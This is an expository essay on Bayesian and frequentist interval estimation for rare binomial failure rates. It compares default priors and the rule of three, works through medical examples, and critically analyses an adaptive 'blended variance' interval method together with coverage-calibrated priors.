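Frank Tuyl, Richard Gerlach and Kerrie Mengersen are the main defenders of the uniform prior for zero counts. One of their premises is that a default prior shouldn't strengthen the evidence from a record with no failures. The likelihood of such a record is already highest at p = 0, and any beta prior with a below 1 has infinite density there. Kerman reports that Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2008), in *A Comparison of Bayes-Laplace, Jeffreys, and Other Priors*, criticized priors with a parameter below 1, especially one close to 0, using examples in which the prior affected the posterior too much. Tuyl (2017), in *A Note on Priors for the Multinomial Model*, makes a similar objection for outcomes with more than two categories. He finds a proposed "overall objective" prior inadequate when some categories have zero counts, and sees no need to abandon the uniform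 prior.

A second premise is that Bayesian and frequentist answers should agree where possible. Tuyl, Gerlach and Mengersen (2009), in *The Rule of Three, its Variants and Extensions*, show that among the common default priors only the uniform prior and one due to Arnold Zellner reproduce the rule of three. Semkow (2023), in *Zero-Class Poisson for Rare-Event Studies*, found no acceptable classical solution for a detector that registers no counts, and anyone who shares that view has no reason to favor a prior because it agrees with a classical bound. But agreement matters a great deal to anyone who needs 95% coverage for a safety claim, because an upper bound below the rule of three's can't provide it.

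Another argument for the uniform prior comes from information theory. *Bayesian Estimation and Regularization Techniques in Categorical Data Analysis* (2025) notes that it has the largest entropy, a measure of spread, of any continuous distribution between 0 and 1. This result depends on measuring spread on the scale of p. On a logarithmic scale, which seems more natural for rates that could be 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million, the uniform prior puts most of its weight on high rates.

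Predictions make these differences easier to judge. If a system completes n trials without failure, the probability that it completes another n without failure is about 2⁻ᵃ, which is 50% under the uniform prior, 71% under the Jeffreys prior and 79% under the neutral prior.

Tuyl and colleagues (2009) correct a related mistake, taking 3 as an upper limit for the number of failures in the second run. The rule of three limits the expected count, and the actual count can be higher. Under the uniform prior, the probability of exactly j failures in the second run is approximately (1/2)ʲ⁺¹. The chance of at most two failures is 87.5%, at most three 93.75%, and at most four 96.9%. Tuyl and colleagues therefore suggest a "Rule of Four" for future failures.

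Harold Jeffreys had the opposite worry, that a perfect record counts for too little under the uniform prior, because that prior never gives any probability to p being exactly zero, however long the record. *Bernoulli Trials With Skewed Propensities for Certification and Validation* (2020) describes a prior Jeffreys proposed in 1961, different from the Beta(1/2, 1/2) prior named after him, which places lumps of probability on p = 0 and p = 1. With a quarter of the probability on each extreme and the rest spread evenly between them, the posterior probability of a perfect system after n clean trials is (n + 1)/(n + 3). This reaches 95% at n = 37, and from then on the 95% upper bound on p is zero. Such a prior makes sense for a general law that may hold without exception. For a complex machine, 37 clean trials are very weak evidence of perfection, and the conclusion comes almost entirely from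 the quarter of the probability placed on p = 0 at the start.

### Centring the posterior on the observed rate

Kerman considers a default prior neutral if its posterior makes p about as likely to lie above the observed rate k/n as below it. For one failure in 40 trials, the posterior probability that p exceeds 1/40 is 72.6% under the uniform prior, 57.0% under Jeffreys, 50.8% under the neutral prior and 37.3% under Haldane. More trials don't help if the failure count stays at one, and the figure under the uniform prior rises to 73.6% as n grows.

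The value 1/3 comes from an approximation for the median of a beta distribution, (a − 1/3)/(a + b − 2/3). Applied to the posterior from a Beta(a, a) prior, it gives

median ≈ (k + a − 1/3)/(n + 2(a − 1/3))

which equals k/n when a = 1/3. On this view the uniform prior isn't neutral at all, because it pulls the median towards 1/2 with the weight of 4/3 of a trial. What others call its conservatism is, for Kerman, a side effect of this pull.

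Kerman calls the even split around the observed rate an intuitively appealing compromise, and says that nobody can show it to be ideal. The argument is weaker still when no failure has been observed, because the observed rate is then zero, p can't lie below it, and no prior can put the posterior median there. Kerman accepts that the posterior quantiles are then "essentially arbitrary" unless the prior contains real information. He offers only a loose criterion, that the probability of p being below 1/n should be closer to 1 than to 0.5. The Jeffreys and neutral priors meet it, but the uniform prior, which gives 63%, does not.

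That criterion rests on an intuition about what to conclude from a clean record. A system with p = 1/n has a 37% chance of a clean record, so the data alone give little reason to rule out rates somewhat above 1/n. Kerman also thinks average performance over many studies matters more than the worst case, and he doubts that real failure rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. He is probably right about the rates, but the neutral bound's 77% coverage is a serious weakness for a regulator who approves systems only after clean records, because the regulator can't assume that low coverage at one failure rate will be offset by higher coverage at another.

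### Replacing the default with what is known

Winkler and colleagues reject the premise, shared by both camps, that a default prior should settle the matter. They argue that it is a mistake to call one default objective when reasonable defaults give very different answers. They add that symmetric priors put half their probability on failure rates above 50%, which nobody believes about a rare event. In practice, a few trials without a failure remove that half, and the priors continue to disagree because of their different shapes near zero. Winkler and colleagues want analysts to state what they know about p before seeing the data and to fit a prior to that knowledge.

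The main example, from Hanley and Lippman-Hand, is a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging. The old agent caused a serious reaction in about 15 of every 10,000 patients. A report on the new one describes 167 patients and no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/167, or 1.8%, which is 12 times the known risk of the old agent.

Winkler and colleagues suppose that, before the report, an expert's average estimate of the new agent's risk was 0.15%, the same as the old agent's risk, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%, five times that estimate. They fit these two statements with a Beta(0.042, 27.96) prior. Adding 167 trials with no failures gives Beta(0.042, 194.96), with a mean of 0.022% and a 95% upper bound of 0.11%. This upper bound is one-sixteenth of the bound from the rule of three, and lower than the old agent's risk.

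Most of this conclusion came from the prior, which gave an 89% probability that the new agent was safer than the old one before anyone had received it. The data from 167 patients raised this to 96%. These data were weak evidence, because the chance of no reactions would be 78% even if the new agent were exactly as risky as the old one. The prior also implied a 66% chance that the risk was below 1 in a million, which the expert never stated. That 66% follows from the prior's very small first parameter, 0.042, which puts it close to Haldane's prior.

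Kerman found that this way of fitting a prior can have more than one answer. In a similar example with 2 events among 1,400 patients, he fixed the mean at the observed rate and the 95th percentile at five times that rate. Both Beta(0.042, 29.38) and Beta(0.224, 156.4) met the conditions, though the second is equivalent to more than five times as many trials. The contrast-agent example also has a second solution, approximately Beta(0.224, 149). After 167 trials without an event, it gives an upper bound of 0.35%, three times the published one.

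Winkler and colleagues anticipated some of this sensitivity. They varied the strength of the prior from 1 to 5,000 patients while keeping the mean at 0.15%, and the upper bound never exceeded 0.4%. Their case against the 1.8% bound therefore holds if the expert has grounds for an average risk near the old agent's. The published 0.11% warrants less confidence. Choosing between the two priors would require also asking an expert about very small risks, such as how likely the risk is to be below 1 in 100,000.

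### When a high bound is not cautious

The other example from Winkler and colleagues concerns the newborn daughter of one of them. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental blood-screening programme for metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negative results. Her parents needed to know the chance that she had the disorder. By Bayes' theorem this is

P(disorder | positive) = ds/(ds + (1 − d)f)

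where d is the prevalence of the disorder, 1 in 250,000, s is the test's sensitivity, 0.999, and f is its false-positive rate. The 13,000 negatives were trials without a false positive, so f is the unknown rate after a clean record.

Setting f to the observed rate of 0 makes the disorder certain after a positive result. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/13,000 for f, and with that value the formula gives a 1.7% chance of the disorder (Winkler and colleagues report 1.8%). A high value of f is cautious when assessing the quality of the test, but dangerous when deciding whether to investigate or treat the child, because it makes the positive result look like a false alarm.

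The right value for f here is its posterior mean, the probability that the next healthy baby tests positive. Winkler and colleagues chose a Beta(1, 999) prior based on medical advice and what was known about the test. The posterior is Beta(1, 13,999) with mean 1/14,000, and the chance of the disorder is 5.3%, three times the "conservative" figure.

The choice of default prior would also have mattered to the parents. The chance of the disorder is 4.9% with the uniform prior, 9.4% with the Jeffreys prior and 13.5% with the neutral prior. Uncertainty about the test's sensitivity matters much less. In *The First Positive* (Smith, Winkler and Fryback, 2000), reducing the sensitivity from 100% to 90%, with f at 1 in 13,000, lowers the chance only from 4.9% to 4.5%.

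### How many failures outweigh the prior

A system with a positive failure rate eventually fails, and the prior matters less as failures accumulate. Fudenberg, He and Imhof (2017), in *Bayesian posteriors for arbitrarily rare events*, studied how much data this takes when the failure rate p may be arbitrarily small. They require the posterior mean to be within a relative error ε of p with probability at least 1 − ε. They prove that this holds when the expected number of failures, np, is at least some number N that depends on ε and the prior but not on p. The best earlier result needed an expected number of failures that grew in proportion to 1/p.

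For the uniform prior the proof is short. The posterior mean is (k + 1)/(n + 2), and a standard inequality applied to its mean squared error shows that the probability of a relative error of ε or more is less than

(np + 1)/(n²p²ε²)

An expected failure count of N = 2/ε³ makes this smaller than ε. For a 50% error, N is 16, and for a 10% error it is 2,000. The inequality is crude, and a normal approximation suggests that about 270 expected failures would be enough for the 10% error. At p = 1 in a million, even the 50% standard takes 16 million trials by the theorem.

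Fudenberg and colleagues also prove that no weaker condition on the expected count would work. This is because, when no failures are observed in n trials, the posterior mean under the uniform prior is about 1/n, whether the true rate is half of 1/n or a thousandth of it.

The theorem covers priors whose density behaves like a power of p near zero, including every beta prior with positive parameters. It fails for a density proportional to exp(−1/p), which vanishes much faster. With that prior, the posterior after 10,000 trials without a failure peaks near 1 in 100, although a system with that failure rate would have only about a 2 in 10⁴⁴ chance of producing such a result. The number of trials needed under this prior grows with 1/p² instead of 1/p. Very pessimistic beta priors come closer to this problem as their first parameter increases. For Beta(j, 1), N must be greater than j/3.

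A second theorem covers comparisons, such as a doctor's choice between a routine operation and a new drug when both have rare complications. The doctor will probably rank them correctly, up to a chosen tolerance, if the expected number of complications from the riskier treatment exceeds a constant and the other treatment has a reasonable share of the cases. The constant again doesn't depend on how rare the complications are. If neither treatment has yet caused a complication, the doctor is far from meeting this condition. With the same default prior for both, the treatment with fewer patients will have the higher posterior mean, regardless of which is safer.

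## Raising the credible level to restore coverage

An analyst can keep the Jeffreys prior and improve coverage by putting more than 95% of the posterior probability in the interval. A 98% credible interval contains the 95% one at every failure count, so it includes the true rate at least as often. However, it is wider, and the analyst needs some way to choose the level.

Albert Antwi, Alexander Boateng and Daniel Maposa propose an automatic way to choose the credible level in *Adaptive Bayesian Interval Estimation for Rare Binomial Events*, published in December 2025. Their method also adjusts the interval with a "blended" variance, but this variance cancels out of the formula, leaving a Jeffreys interval at a level of about 98%.

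### The variance-blending method

The width of the Jeffreys interval already scales with the proportion. In Antwi and colleagues' simulations with 10,000 trials, its average width rises from 0.00027 at p = 1 in 100,000 to 0.0039 at p = 1 in 100. Yet Antwi and colleagues argue that existing intervals have fixed error margins, and they cite McGrath and Burke for using relative margins instead. McGrath and Burke used relative margins to judge intervals, not to alter them.

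The method starts from the Jeffreys posterior, Beta(k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2), and takes equal-tailed limits at a credible level φ:

l = B((1 − φ)/2; k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2) and u = B((1 + φ)/2; k + 1/2, n − k + 1/2)

It converts both limits to the logit scale, which spreads out values close to 0 or 1, and finds the centre c and half-width h of the converted interval:

L = ln(l/(1 − l)) and U = ln(u/(1 − u))

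c = (L + U)/2 and h = (U − L)/2

The blended variance is the sum of three terms:

V = 1/(np̂(1 − p̂) + ε) + γ²/n + z²[p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/(4n²)]

The first term is the sampling variance of the observed rate on the logit scale, with ε = 10⁻⁸ added to prevent division by zero. The gamma term, γ²/n, is a penalty meant to stabilize small samples. Antwi and colleagues set γ to 1, which they compare to adding one imaginary observation. They warn that a smaller value could cause undercoverage and a larger one would make the interval too wide. The last term is a squared margin of error taken from the Wilson interval.

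With SE for the square root of V, the adjusted margin is

δ = h × SE/max(SE, ε)

The method then converts c − δ and c + δ back to probabilities, which are the reported limits:

1/(1 + exp(−(c − δ))) and 1/(1 + exp(−(c + δ)))

The method chooses φ by trying levels from 0.98 to 0.999. At each level, it simulates 6,000 samples from a given n and p and records the coverage and the median width. It selects the level with the smallest median width among those with at least 95% coverage. It then checks this choice on a further 500 samples and uses φ = 0.985 instead if their coverage is below 95%.

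### What the simulations found

Antwi and colleagues tested nine values of p, from 0.00001 to 0.99999, at seven sample sizes from 5 to 10,000. For each of the 63 combinations, they simulated 5,000 samples and compared their method with the 95% Jeffreys and Wilson intervals, but not with Clopper-Pearson. Some of the results for small p are below.

| p | n | Jeffreys coverage | Wilson coverage | Blended coverage | Jeffreys width | Wilson width | Blended width |
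|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 10 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 0.217 | 0.278 | 0.276 |
| 0.00001 | 5,000 | 94.78% | 94.78% | 94.78% | 0.00052 | 0.00079 | 0.00069 |
| 0.00001 | 10,000 | 90.36% | 90.36% | 99.18% | 0.00027 | 0.00040 | 0.00036 |
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 90.52% | 90.52% | 99.50% | 0.00271 | 0.00399 | 0.00354 |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 98.02% | 91.72% | 98.02% | 0.00043 | 0.00053 | 0.00054 |
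| 0.001 | 5,000 | 92.92% | 96.22% | 98.20% | 0.00177 | 0.00188 | 0.00212 |

The paper's main example uses p = 0.00001 and 10,000 trials. The blended interval covers p in 99.18% of samples, and the other two intervals each cover it in 90.36%. The exact coverage probabilities are 99.5% and 90.5%.

The paper reports coverage below 95% in 1 of 63 cases for the blended interval, 9 for Jeffreys and 8 for Wilson. Those counts match its published tables only for the 21 cases with p at or below 0.001. Over all 63 cases, the tables show 2 shortfalls for the blended interval and 25 for each of the others. Many of these shortfalls are tiny, and some are only simulation error. That includes both of the blended interval's shortfalls, at p = 0.00001 with 5,000 trials and p = 0.01 with 5 trials, where exact coverage is 95.1%.

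The Jeffreys interval has zero coverage at p = 0.00001 with both 5 and 10 trials because Antwi and colleagues use the strict equal-tailed interval, which doesn't set the lower limit to zero when no trials fail. With 10 trials and no failures, the lower limit is about 0.000048, which is above the true rate. With 50 trials, it is just below 0.00001, and coverage rises to 99.9%. The same problem occurs at p = 0.99999, where the upper limit is too low when every trial fails. Using zero as the lower limit in the first case and one as the upper limit in the second would remove all four cases of zero coverage without changing the credible level.

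### The blended variance cancels

The ratio SE/max(SE, ε) equals 1 whenever SE is at least ε, or 10⁻⁸. Since p̂(1 − p̂) is never more than 1/4, the sampling term is at least about 4/n, and SE is at least about 2/√n. It could fall below 10⁻⁸ only with more than 4 × 10¹⁶ trials. In any realistic sample, therefore, δ = h, and the final limits are

c − h = L and c + h = U

Converting L and U back to probabilities returns l and u, the Jeffreys limits at level φ. The gamma term, the Wilson term and the logit conversion have no effect on the answer, so the choice of γ doesn't matter.

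With no failures in 10,000 trials and φ = 0.98, the Jeffreys limits are 7.9 in a billion and 3.32 in 10,000, or −18.66 and −8.01 on the logit scale, so h is 5.33. Because the observed rate is zero, the sampling term is 1/ε, or 100 million, and SE is 10,000. The margin is 5.33 × 10,000/10,000 = 5.33, the same as h.

For 10 trials without a failure, the 98% Jeffreys interval runs from 0.000008 to 0.27628, a width of 0.2763. This agrees with the blended width of 0.27627 that the paper reports at level 0.98 for p = 0.00001, where nearly every sample of 10 has no failures.

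The idea would still fail without the division. If h were only multiplied by SE, the interval after a record with no failures would run from 0 to 1, because SE is then 10,000. After 100 failures in a very large sample, SE would be about 0.1, so the interval would have a tenth of its proper half-width and its coverage would be about 18%.

Raising φ widens the interval, as Antwi and colleagues say when discussing the simulations. However, they also derive a width proportional to 1 − φ and conclude that raising φ narrows the interval. They mistake the probability in one tail, (1 − φ)/2, for the probability between the median and the limit, φ/2.

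### Which failure counts gain coverage

The blended interval's gains come entirely from its higher credible level. At p = 0.00001 and n = 10,000, the expected count is 0.1. A sample has no failures with probability 90.5% and exactly one with probability 9.0%. After one failure, the 95% Jeffreys interval starts at 0.108/n, slightly above the true rate of 0.1/n, so only samples with no failures give an interval that contains p. The 98% interval after one failure starts at 0.057/n and contains p. Coverage therefore rises by the probability of exactly one failure, from 90.5% to 99.5%.

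A credible level of 95.5% would have been enough for the interval to include p after one failure. Raising the level further, up to about 99.8%, widens the interval but doesn't change coverage at this p and n.

At other rates, a higher level widens the interval without improving coverage. With p = 0.0001 and 10,000 trials, the expected count is 1. The 95% and 98% Jeffreys intervals both contain p only when there are three or fewer failures, so both have 98% coverage, but the blended interval is about 26% wider. In 13 of the 21 cases with p at or below 0.001, the blended and Jeffreys intervals have identical simulated coverage.

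For rare failures in large samples, the limits at each level are the following values divided by n. The lower limit at k = 0 is zero by convention.

| Failures k | Jeffreys 95% | Jeffreys 98% | Jeffreys 98.5% | Clopper-Pearson 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 2.51 | 0 to 3.32 | 0 to 3.57 | 0 to 3.69 |
| 1 | 0.108 to 4.67 | 0.057 to 5.67 | 0.047 to 5.98 | 0.025 to 5.57 |
| 2 | 0.416 to 6.42 | 0.277 to 7.54 | 0.245 to 7.89 | 0.242 to 7.22 |
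| 3 | 0.845 to 8.01 | 0.620 to 9.24 | 0.564 to 9.61 | 0.619 to 8.77 |

Coverage of the 98% interval still falls to 94.4% just below an expected count of 0.057, where one failure gives an interval that lies entirely above the true rate. At a credible level of 98.5%, the corresponding dip is to 95.4%, the lowest coverage for any p. For samples of several thousand trials, and with the zero endpoint, the lowest credible level that keeps coverage at 95% or more for every p is about 98.3%. An analyst can calculate this level once and use it for all later samples without knowing p.

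### A fixed level would do as well

Antwi and colleagues oppose a fixed credible level because sample sizes and proportions vary so much. They say that fixing φ at 0.98 could give too little coverage with n = 10 and a proportion of 0.0001, or needlessly wide intervals with n = 10,000 and a proportion of 0.5. Their results don't support the first example, since the tuned level for n = 10 and p = 0.0001 was also 0.98 and coverage was 99.96%. In the second example, a search that starts at 0.98 can't choose a lower level, so the tuned interval would be at least as wide as the fixed one.

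All the tuned levels in the published simulation tables lie between 0.980 and 0.985. Most are exactly 0.980, the lowest level on the grid, because that level usually meets the coverage target and the search stops there. In the text, Antwi and colleagues say the level rises to 0.99 for p = 0.0001 and n = 10, but their table gives 0.98.

A fixed credible level of 98.5% would have matched or exceeded the tuned method's coverage in all 63 cases, because its interval contains the tuned one at every failure count. It would also have removed both of the method's reported shortfalls. With p = 0.00001 and n = 5,000 trials, p equals 0.05/n. After one failure, the 98% interval starts at 0.057/n and excludes p, while the 98.5% interval starts at 0.047/n and includes it. Coverage would therefore rise from 95.1% to 99.9%.

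The other shortfall shows how much the tuned level depends on chance. With five trials, p = 0.01 and p = 0.99 are the same problem with failures and successes exchanged, so they should get the same level. But the reported levels are 0.980 and 0.985, with coverage of 94.9% and 99.8%. At level 0.98 the exact coverage is 95.1% in both cases, so close to the target that a check on 500 simulated samples would fail about 40% of the time. Antwi and colleagues list computing time among the method's drawbacks, and their largest configuration took 87.5 seconds. Summing binomial probabilities would give the exact coverage almost instantly and remove this randomness.

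An interval with a raised credible level, whether tuned or fixed, should be compared with the Clopper-Pearson interval, which guarantees 95% coverage without tuning. When no failures are observed, the 98% Jeffreys interval is 10% narrower than the Clopper-Pearson interval, and the 98.5% Jeffreys interval is 3% narrower. With one or more failures, the Clopper-Pearson interval is narrower than both, which agrees with Thulin's conclusion about approximate intervals with raised levels.

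A higher level also widens the interval in large samples, where the ordinary Jeffreys interval already has nearly correct coverage. When failures are numerous, the 98% interval is about 19% wider than the 95% one and needs about 41% more trials to match its width. Antwi and colleagues state that their interval approaches nominal coverage as n grows, but with a minimum level of 0.98, its coverage approaches 98% rather than 95%.

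After no failures in n trials, the one-sided 95% Jeffreys upper bound is 1.92/n, and its coverage can be as low as 85.3%. Raising the credible level to 98.6% gives 3.00/n, the rule of three, and brings the lowest coverage up to 95%. The two-sided 98% interval has an upper limit of 3.32/n, which is higher than a one-sided 95% bound needs to be.

Under the Jeffreys prior, a 98% credible interval contains 98% of the posterior probability, whatever its coverage. If an analyst calls it a 95% interval, the 95% refers to coverage. A reader who takes 95% as the posterior probability that p lies in the interval will understate that probability, which is 98%.

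### The COVID-19 application

Antwi and colleagues also applied the method to COVID-19 death and recovery rates, using national totals from the website Worldometer. They treated each country's reported rate as the true p and its number of cases as n, then simulated samples from those values. This second simulation doesn't test whether the intervals contain an independently known rate.

In most of the examples, the expected count is too large for the events to be rare in the sense that matters for coverage. Australia's death rate was only 0.206%, but with 11.9 million cases the expected count is about 24,400. All the standard intervals work well in such samples. For the seven countries with large samples, simulated coverage of the death rate was 94.5% to 95.3% for the Jeffreys interval and 97.7% to 98.1% for the blended one, about what 95% and 98% intervals should give. For Ghana, the blended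 interval was 18% wider than the Jeffreys interval.

Western Sahara, with 10 cases and one death, was the exception. The blended interval's higher credible level increased the average width from the Jeffreys interval's 0.344 to 0.409 but left coverage at 98.7%.

The table of recovery rates contains errors that affect one of the paper's conclusions. It gives identical coverage for Western Sahara, with 10 cases, and the United States, with 111.8 million: 98.600% for Jeffreys and 92.683% for Wilson. With a sample as large as the American one, both intervals should cover p very close to 95% of the time and hardly differ. The American figures are almost certainly a copying error, but Antwi and colleagues cite the 92.683% as evidence that their method is more robust than Wilson's near the boundary.

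Other rows seem misaligned. At Ghana's listed recovery rate of 90% and sample of 171,889, a 95% interval should be about 0.0028 wide, but the table gives 0.00087, which fits the rate listed for South Africa. South Africa's width fits the rate listed for Australia.

### Tuning at a rate nobody knows

The simulations use a φ chosen separately for each true p, then measure coverage at that same p. A user doesn't know p, which is what the interval is meant to estimate. The paper's advice on which grid to search has the same problem, because it depends on the true p. For n of at least 50, it recommends 0.980 to 0.990 when p is at most 0.0001, and 0.980 to 0.985 when p is between 0.01 and 0.99.

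An earlier preprint of the paper, posted in November 2025, shows how much the tuning can exploit knowledge of p. Its grid of credible levels ran from 0.90 to 0.999, with a fallback of 0.975. At p = 0.00001 and n = 1,000, the search chose the lowest level, 0.90. The resulting interval had an average width of 0.00194, compared with 0.00253 for the 95% Jeffreys interval. Both had 98.88% coverage. Based on such results, the preprint described the blended intervals as consistently narrower than both competitors once n reached 100.

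The narrower interval works at p = 0.00001 because about 99% of samples have no failures, and a 90% interval computed from such a sample easily contains p. It would work much less well at a higher rate. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit of a 90% Jeffreys interval is 1.92 in 1,000. A system with a failure rate of 2 in 1,000 has a 13.5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure, and the interval would then miss the true rate. If the width may depend on the true p, there is no reason to stop at 90%, since an interval containing only p would have zero width and perfect coverage.

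Many of the preprint's levels can be predicted from this dependence on p. With 10 trials and p = 0.00001, the search selected 0.9782, the lowest level on its grid at which the interval for zero failures includes p. With 10,000 trials and the same p, it selected 0.9573, the first grid point above the 0.955 needed to include p after one failure. The published version's higher minimum removes most of this tailoring to p, and therefore most of the adaptation.

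A user could replace the unknown p with the observed rate k/n. If no failures have occurred, that rate is zero, so every simulated sample also has no failures. The strict Jeffreys interval has a positive lower limit, so it never contains zero and simulated coverage is 0% at every level. The check fails, and the method falls back on 0.985. If at least one failure has occurred, the 98% interval passes the simulated test comfortably, and the search returns 0.98 apart from occasional simulation error.

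In practice, the published method gives a 98.5% Jeffreys interval when no failures are observed and a 98% one otherwise. This rule is reasonable. In large samples its coverage falls no lower than 94.4%, except at expected counts below about 0.00004, where coverage drops to zero because the interval for zero failures starts above zero. But the user could apply the rule without running any simulations.

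With the preprint's wider grid, using the observed rate would do more harm. After one failure in 10,000 trials, the search would treat the expected count as 1 and choose a level of about 92%, which gives an interval starting at about 0.15/n. If the true expected count were just below 0.15, every sample with one failure would give an interval that excluded the true rate, and coverage would be about 86%.

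Adjusting the level based on an estimate has a longer history and a sounder basis in other problems. Loh proposed in *Calibrating Confidence Coefficients* (1987) estimating an interval's true coverage by simulating from a distribution fitted to the data, then changing the nominal level to correct it. If the target is 90% coverage but a nominal 90% interval achieves only 70% in the simulation, Loh's one-step rule interpolates between that result and the point where nominal level and coverage are both 100%, which gives a new nominal level of 96.67%.

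Loh proved that this correction works in large samples for a standard interval for a variance, provided that the data have a finite sixth moment, which excludes distributions with very heavy tails. The correction is less reliable in smaller samples. For exponentially distributed data with 25 observations, the nominal 90% interval had true coverage of about 64%, but the estimated coverage averaged 76.5%. With 50 observations, true coverage was still 64%, and the average estimate was closer, at 70.6%.

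The method relies on the fitted distribution becoming close enough to the true one that intervals have nearly the same coverage under both. For rare failures, coverage depends on the expected count, and estimating p by k/n makes the estimated count k, which is always a whole number. When the true expected count is 0.1, the estimate is usually 0 and sometimes 1, and the intervals' coverage differs sharply among these three values. Running more trials doesn't help if p is so small that the expected count stays low.

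In *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, Thulin averages coverage over many possible rates, which avoids tuning the interval to one guess of the rate. His example is a vaccine study in which 4 of 96 young children caught influenza. The ordinary Clopper-Pearson interval is 1.2% to 10.3%. Averaging over a uniform prior lowers the confidence level to 93.0% and gives 1.3% to 9.8%. Averaging over the posterior from a Jeffreys prior lowers it to 90.6% and gives 1.4% to 9.4%.

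With the uniform prior, the adjusted level depends only on n, so coverage can't fall below 93.0% at any p. With the posterior, the level also depends on the number of failures, and no such simple guarantee holds. If no failures have been observed, the posterior is concentrated on low failure rates, so the adjustment gives little weight to coverage at higher rates, where the dangerous errors occur.

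*Conditional calibration and the sage statistician* describes Bayesian calibration that holds whatever truth generated the data as "essentially impossible in practice". Frequentist coverage is an exception when the binomial model holds, because p is the only unknown and an analyst can check coverage at every value of it. Antwi and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes independent trials, and suggest extending it to overdispersed data, in which failures vary more than the binomial model allows, and testing it in areas such as reliability engineering. PREreview, a site for public reviews of preprints, invites comments on the preprint, but no published reply or correction seems to have appeared in 2026.

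No level in the method's grid can make up for strong dependence between trials. With no observed failures, moving from a 95% Jeffreys interval to a 99.9% one raises the upper limit from 2.51/n to 6.06/n, a factor of 2.4. If 10,000 dependent trials carry as much information as 1,000 independent ones, the 95% limit should be ten times as high.

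## Choosing the prior to control coverage

An analyst can also reach a coverage target by keeping the credible level at 95% and changing the prior. The analyst then chooses the prior for how its intervals perform in repeated samples, whether or not it reflects anyone's beliefs. *Frequentist Evaluation of Intervals Estimated for a Binomial Parameter* (2009) notes a long-standing interest in such priors, but also cites a warning from the statistician John Copas that a Bayesian derivation doesn't by itself produce good coverage.

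### One parameter between Clopper-Pearson and Jeffreys

Robert Lyles, Paul Weiss and Lance Waller use two priors for a single interval in *Calibrated Bayesian Credible Intervals for Binomial Proportions* (2020). The lower limit comes from a Beta(κ, 1 − κ) prior and the upper limit from its mirror image, Beta(1 − κ, κ), with κ between 0 and 1/2. After k failures in n trials, the 95% limits are

B(0.025; k + κ, n − k + 1 − κ) and B(0.975; k + 1 − κ, n − k + κ)

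At κ = 1/2 both priors are the Jeffreys prior, which gives the Jeffreys interval. At κ = 0 the beta parameters match those of the Clopper-Pearson limits. Raising κ narrows the interval at every failure count.

With no failures in a large sample, the upper limit is the 97.5th percentile of Gamma(1 − κ, 1) divided by n. The table shows how this limit and the lower limit after one failure change with κ. The other two columns give the highest chance, at small failure rates, that each limit falls on the wrong side of p.

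| κ | Upper limit at k = 0, times n | Highest chance that the upper limit is too low | Lower limit at k = 1, times n | Highest chance that the lower limit is too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Clopper-Pearson) | 3.69 | 2.5% | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 0.2 | 3.25 | 3.9% | 0.051 | 5.0% |
| 0.25 | 3.14 | 4.3% | 0.059 | 5.8% |
| 0.5 (Jeffreys) | 2.51 | 8.1% | 0.108 | 10.2% |

As with the one-sided bounds, the upper limit fails most often when the true rate is just above the limit given by zero failures. Unusually high counts add some misses because they put the lower limit above the true rate. Two-sided coverage just above the zero-failure limit is 96.2% for κ = 0, 94.1% for κ = 0.25 and 90.4% for κ = 0.5 (the Jeffreys prior). With no failures in 10,000 trials, moving from Jeffreys to κ = 0.25 raises the upper limit from 2.5 to 3.1 in 10,000 and removes most of the coverage shortfall at the worst nearby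 rate.

### Averaging the misses over regions

Lyles and colleagues choose κ by limiting two error rates separately. The lower miss rate is the probability that the lower limit lies above p, and the upper miss rate is the probability that the upper limit lies below p. They divide the range of p into regions, average each miss rate over each region, and require every average to be at most α/2, or 2.5% for a 95% interval. Both miss rates rise with κ, so the largest κ that meets this requirement gives the narrowest acceptable interval, and a computer can find this κ quickly. They report that the main benefit is a better balance between lower and upper misses.

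To control coverage where failures are rare, the regions near zero must have widths comparable to 1/n, because averaging over a wide region hides the misses there, just as averaging over all p does. With 10,000 trials, the Jeffreys upper miss rate averages 3.3% between expected counts of 2.51 and 4.67, but that range is only 0.2% of a region from p = 0 to p = 0.1. In the region with expected counts from 0 to 0.1, the Jeffreys lower miss rate averages 4.8%, and κ would have to fall to about 0.31 to bring that average down to 2.5%.

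Garthwaite, Moustafa and Elfadaly (2021), in *Locally correct confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*, examined a similar criterion with equal-width regions, but allowed every endpoint to vary freely. With a single region and n = 10, the shortest 90% interval was 0.3445 to 0.6555 for every count from three to seven, which is unsatisfactory. For a 97.5% upper limit with n = 20, they needed at least 48 regions to avoid repeated endpoints, and with that many regions coverage was often well above the target. The method of Lyles and colleagues can't produce repeated endpoints, because it tunes only κ and the beta quantiles always increase with the failure count. However, its coverage is also often well above the target when the regions are very narrow, because they push κ towards 0 and the interval towards Clopper-Pearson.

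Garthwaite and colleagues prefer to average one-sided coverage between consecutive jumps in the coverage curve. The jumps near zero move closer together as n grows, so the averaging regions adjust to the sample size. In the family proposed by Lyles and colleagues, the largest κ that meets this standard for rare failures is just under 0.2. The lower limit imposes this bound, so an analyst who needs only the upper limit could use a κ of about 0.38, which gives 2.83/n when no failures are observed. A system with a failure rate just above that limit would still have a 5.9% chance of showing no failures, more than twice the nominal 2.5%.

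The mid-P interval also meets the standard of Garthwaite and colleagues, who prove this for samples smaller than 200. They also show that no other non-random method gives one-sided coverage closer to the nominal level at any p. They see little reason to replace Clopper-Pearson in large samples, where they expect its excess coverage to become negligible. The excess does become negligible for a fixed p, but when no failures have been observed, the Clopper-Pearson upper limit is 23% above the mid-P limit at any large n.

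### A prior used only as a weight

The prior has a smaller role in Thulin's *Coverage-adjusted confidence intervals for a binomial proportion*. The prior density f(p) serves only to set the Clopper-Pearson level, 1 − α′:

∫ coverage(p; α′) f(p) dp = 0.95

Average coverage falls steadily as α′ rises, so repeatedly halving a range of candidate values finds the solution. Thulin describes f as a weight function and suggests choosing it depending on where p probably lies. He suggests Beta(1/2, 1/2) for p near 0 or 1, the uniform distribution for p near 1/4 or 3/4, and Beta(2, 2) for p near 1/2.

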